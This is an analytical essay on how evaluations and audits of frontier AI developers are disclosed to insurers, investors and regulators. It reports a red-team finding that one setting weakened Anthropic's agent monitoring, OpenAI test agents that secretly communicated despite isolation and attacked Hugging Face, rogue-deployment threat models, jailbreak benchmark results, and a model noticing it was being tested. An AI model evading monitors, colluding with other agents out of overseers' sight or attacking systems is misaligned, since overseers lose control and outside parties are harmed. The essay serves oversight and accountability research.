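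In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a setting that, when changed, made the system much less likely to monitor an agent. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. In its public account, METR mentions no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act.

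The results went into METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so an insurer could use the report to judge the industry's risk but not to decide whether Google should pay a higher premium than Meta.

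The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back when they had questions about the data or found gaps in it. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

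OpenAI limited the investigators to a range of dates that excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report. An investor could learn from the public report that OpenAI's controls had failed badly, but not how often similar failures occurred or whether OpenAI had fixed the causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

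### How much to publish

Evaluators and developers normally agree in advance on what the public will see. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication, and suggest that a summary could include a standard rating. The table treats the rating as a separate level, since a regulator could publish one on its own:

| What the public sees | What an insurer could do | What an investor could do |
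|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask every applicant whether anyone has examined its models | Very little |
| That a review took place | Ask for the report before quoting a price | Ask managers what it found |
| A rating | Charge poorly rated developers more | Compare developers, if evaluators used the same standard |
| A summary | Make cover conditional on fixing a particular weakness | Estimate whether repairs will delay a release |
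| A detailed report | Check the evidence and make its own estimate of the risk | Decide whether the evaluators were too harsh or too lenient |

Knowing only that a review took place can tell outsiders a lot. The invented test described earlier raises 160 alarms among 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. If only half of the models undergo the test and developers block every report of an alarm, 80 alarms go unreported. When reviews are secret, outsiders can't distinguish these 80 models from the 500 that nobody tested, and about 15 percent of the combined 580 are dangerous. If developers must announce each review, outsiders can separate the two groups. The chance of danger is then 10 percent for an untested model and 44 percent for one whose developer blocked the report.

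METR allowed each of the four companies in its risk report to withdraw without the public knowing. This probably made them more willing to take part, but if a fifth company had joined and then left because of what METR found, readers would not know.

Misuse is the best reason to keep some findings secret. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help a terrorist, and one that explains how to avoid a developer's monitoring could help future AI models, since developers train them on text from the internet. But evaluators can usually leave out the method and still publish what an insurer needs to know, such as how often the safeguards failed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with known techniques for bypassing safeguards. They reported that unsafe responses rose from about 11 to 19 percent, but reserved the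 prompts and code for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

This solution is imperfect, because an attacker can learn which model to use even from a bare result. Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the problem would help. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A developer that cannot fix a dangerous model within a reasonable time should probably withdraw it, after which it would have less reason to keep the result secret.

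Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold results, because a competitor might learn a lot from a developer's training methods but much less from how many times its safeguards failed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions.

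Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might fear a similar order for an evaluator's report. Fear of lawsuits is a good reason for a developer to want secrecy, but it doesn't justify secrecy from the public's point of view, because victims may need the report to prove their case.

Developers could also show the full report to selected outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. This would work well for insurers, who can legally use private information to set a premium, but not for investors who want to trade a listed developer's shares, because insider-trading law applies to them too. Confidential sharing can therefore improve the terms of an insurance policy without making the share price more informative.

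### Audits by private firms

Governments may not have enough experts to examine every frontier developer themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors do much of this work. The auditors would use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and examine the whole company instead of a single model. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would see the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

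The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, where auditors get more access and take less on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An insurer that relies on an audit today therefore accepts some risk that the developer misled the auditor.

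Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could profit from audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. This is a reason to have someone else check the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The paper recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

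Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have proposed a system in which governments set safety goals and license private firms to ensure developers meet them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would similarly have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

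The legal defence in SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek certificates, but it would also have made insurance premiums harder to interpret. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million a year to lawsuits, and a certificate would block half of them. Its insurer could then charge less even if the model was no safer. An outsider who saw the lower premium might wrongly conclude that the certifier had found good safeguards.

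### Capture, scarce experts and false reassurance

Evaluators may go easy on the companies they examine. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected the design of its risk report and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant. While writing its report on OpenAI, its staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

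According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers provide access and computing. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, it used about $400,000 of free computing. Above all, METR needs developers' permission to come in, so a legal right of entry like the European Commission's would do more for its independence than a new source of income. The usual remedy of stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would not solve this problem.

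Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce their temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make them harder to recruit, and there are already too few of them.

The OpenAI investigation shows how serious this shortage is. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning. Reading them all at two hours each would have taken the three of them almost 22 weeks. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR warns were often unreliable. A continuous assessment would need far more staff. Each US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and a frontier developer's systems probably change much faster than a reactor.

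Supporters of audits reply that steady demand would attract more people to the work, and that evaluators can save time by sharing methods and standard contracts. This seems right in the long run, but a law that requires audits before enough good auditors exist may mostly produce superficial audits. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Even an excellent auditor cannot prove that a model is safe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a general-purpose model has practically unlimited uses, so no finite set of tests can rule out every failure. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Apollo Research examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked in more than half of the scenarios that it might be in a test. Apollo thought this awareness could partly explain why the model rarely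 behaved deceptively.

Even an accurate audit can also do harm if people respond to a pass by taking more risks. Suppose an audit lowers the estimated chance of a serious failure from 10 to 4 percent. Hospitals and banks then adopt the model, so a failure would cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion. The expected damage rises from $100 million to $120 million.

An audit should make a developer's claims easier to check, not certify that its models are safe. Navaie compares audits to clinical trials, which cannot cover every patient but still make claims about drugs more reliable. Brundage and colleagues would also have an auditor's conclusions carry conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. An insurer could write the same conditions into its policy, but ordinary customers may notice only that the model passed.

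### What a regulator's action or silence reveals

A regulator that examines models in secret can still inform the public through what it does. Suppose it tests all 1,000 models in the example and halts the release of every one that sets off the alarm. Outsiders who know this learn as much as if it had published every result, because they can infer that a halted model has a 44 percent chance of being dangerous and a released one about 3.6 percent.

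Outsiders learn much less if they cannot tell which models the regulator has examined. If it tests one in five of 1,000 models and halts the 32 it flags, about 8.9 percent of the remaining 968 are dangerous, so its silence about a particular model barely lowers the original estimate of 10 percent. The European Commission's silence is currently hard to interpret because officials may have examined a model and found nothing wrong, or may never have examined it.

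A regulator's actions can be ambiguous too. The Commission could fine a developer either for failing to supply a document or for failing to control a dangerous model. If it didn't explain the fine, investors might sell shares in a company that had only failed to supply a document. Developers may also delay a release at a regulator's private request and give the public a different reason, or none.

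A regulator can sometimes do more good by keeping its findings confidential. Suppose it tests all 1,000 models and gets developers to fix the 70 dangerous ones it detects before release. Only 30 dangerous models remain, so the public is much safer, but outsiders can't tell which models needed repairs. A shareholder might want to know, because a developer that keeps needing the regulator's help is probably badly run. Someone living near a hospital that uses a repaired model benefits much more from the repair than from knowing about it.

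US bank regulators keep their examination ratings secret but publish formal orders against banks. Allen Berger and Sally Davies found in a 1998 study that when examiners secretly downgraded a bank, its share price tended to reflect the bad news later. Confidential examinations of AI developers might also inform investors eventually, particularly if the developer is publicly traded and must disclose important problems. But a dangerous capability may never show up in a developer's accounts, whereas bad loans usually show up in a bank's accounts within a few years.

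A regulator could make its silence easier to interpret by publishing a list of the models it has examined and the number that developers had to change, without revealing what was wrong with them. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which companies had to change their models, and some developers would object to the list for that reason.
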